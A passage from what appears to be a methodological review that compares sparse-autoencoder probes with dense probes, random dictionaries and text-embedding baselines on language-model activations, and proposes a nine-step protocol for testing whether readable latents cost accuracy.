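| public SAE, readable latents | 0.952 | 0.882 | 0.930 |
| SAE fine-tuned on the task's texts, all latents | 0.978 | 0.959 | 0.953 |
| SAE fine-tuned on the task's texts, readable latents | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 |

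The performance lost by using only readable latents depends on the SAE. For the public SAE, the loss is 0.019 on familiar data and 0.060 on the COLING test. For the fine-tuned SAE, it is less than 0.01 on all three test sets.

The comparison does not show how much predictive information the SAE loses, because it lacks a dense probe on the unmodified model with the same pooling. On unfamiliar texts, the SAE detectors beat the fine-tuned Gemma in seven of the table's eight comparisons, but fine-tuning may have made that model too specialised to its training data. A dense probe on the original activations might do as well as the SAE latents.

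### Weak and strong baselines

A second comparison with the dense layer in Shen's paper favours the SAE. On completion, the concept probe beats a probe on "dense neurons" by 7.9 points, with an interval from 4.2 to 11.5. But the neuron probe scores only 56.9, compared with 70.4 for the probe on the full activations of the same layer.

The neuron probe uses very little of the activation. Shen set all negative entries to zero, kept the two largest of the 4,096 entries on each token, and recorded only whether each neuron was ever kept. Two out of 4,096 is about the same fraction as the SAE's 24 out of 65,536, but the SAE's training concentrates information in a few latents, and nothing concentrates it in a few neurons. The massive activations that Delisle and Tan study may also take up the two places repeatedly. Shen required each neuron to appear in between 1% and 50% of the training protocols.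 Only 96 neurons did, and the probe used 92 of them.

This baseline makes more sense for comparing readability, which was Shen's main purpose. In the naming test, 46% of the SAE latents passed, compared with 25% of the neurons and 20% of the latents from a random dictionary. A comparison with this baseline is not evidence that the SAE preserves accuracy.

The random dictionary is a stronger baseline. It is the same size as the SAE and also keeps 24 latents per token, but its directions are random. It scored 62.9 on completion, 1.8 points below the SAE, and the interval for the SAE's lead runs from −1.2 to +4.9. The SAE's training clearly made the latents easier to name, but its effect on accuracy is uncertain.

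MedCPT, an ordinary text embedding, provides a baseline that doesn't use Llama's activations. It averages 70.3 over the four tasks, compared with 69.7 for the concept probe and 74.5 for the dense probe. The binary concepts therefore lose essentially all of the dense probe's advantage over MedCPT. The concepts are still easier to read than MedCPT vectors, which are no easier to read than dense activations.

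A classifier on word counts would be a more direct comparison, because it takes little compute and people can read its weights. Shen does not report one. If such a classifier also reached about 65 on completion, the argument for the concept probe would have to be that concepts are more useful to a reader than words.

### A protocol

A convincing test of no cost would combine the following steps. Each one prevents a particular mistake.

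1. Choose the classifier, the score and the margin before looking at the test results, and say whether the claim concerns every task or the average. This prevents researchers from fitting the claim to the results. The score should match the use. When Dugan and colleagues put an SAE on their fine-tuned detector, AUC on one set of new texts fell only from 0.925 to 0.910. But with 5% false alarms, the share of AI texts caught fell from 77.9% to 63.5%.

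2. Check that the tasks can reveal a loss. A good dense probe should clearly beat a simple baseline and stay below a perfect score. Dugan and colleagues also tested detectors on AI-written peer reviews, where the style counts, the neural detector and the SAE detectors all had AUCs of essentially 1. Equality on such a task says almost nothing about the SAE.

3. Give the dense and SAE probes the same tokens, training examples and range of settings, and choose between settings on validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that "equivalent effort should be put into optimizing baselines". The dense side should include attention pooling, and it should not have to select its inputs one at a time, because a dense probe may need many entries that are individually weak. This step catches an apparent SAE advantage that comes from a poor dense probe.

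4. Train separate probes on the activation x, the full code z, the k selected latents and the reconstruction x̂, then test whether adding the error e to z or x̂ helps. Together, these tests separate the cost of the SAE from the cost of a short list. Without this step, researchers can blame the SAE for a loss that comes from selection, or miss a loss in the SAE because pooling made up for it. Shen tested neither x̂ nor e.

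5. Include several cheap alternatives. A probe on k principal components shows whether any compact summary of the activations would do as well as k latents. A random dictionary shows what training added, and Korznikov and colleagues offer their partly frozen versions as a reusable set of controls. Word counts and text embeddings show whether the task needs the language model's activations at all. These baselines catch the mistake of crediting the SAE for accuracy that is available without it.

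6. Compute paired intervals for the differences and collect enough test examples for the chosen margin. This keeps a small, noisy experiment from passing as evidence of equality. If a large enough test is impossible, the honest result is that the data can't exclude the loss.

7. Repeat the experiment with several SAEs trained from different random starts, and with different training samples for the probes. A bootstrap over test trials treats the SAE and probe as fixed, so it misses this variation. All of Shen's results come from one SAE at one layer of one model. The explanations may vary more than the accuracy. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that about 47 of the 50 latents most important for next-token prediction had no close match in an SAE trained from another start, and latents important to a probe could be unstable too.

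8. Test on data that differ from the training data in ways that matter for the intended use. For clinical trials, these could be later trials or diseases absent from the training set. In the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, strong evidence for a predictive claim also requires checks for confounding, leaked labels and badly calibrated probabilities. A shifted test catches losses that ordinary test data hide, as happened with the reconstruction probes for harmful requests.

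9. Report the accuracy of the probe that people will read, with its own interval against the dense probe, and retest the latents' names on text that played no part in choosing them. This prevents a paper from taking its accuracy from one probe and its explanations from another. For SAE-Audit, the relevant completion score is 64.8, not 69.3.
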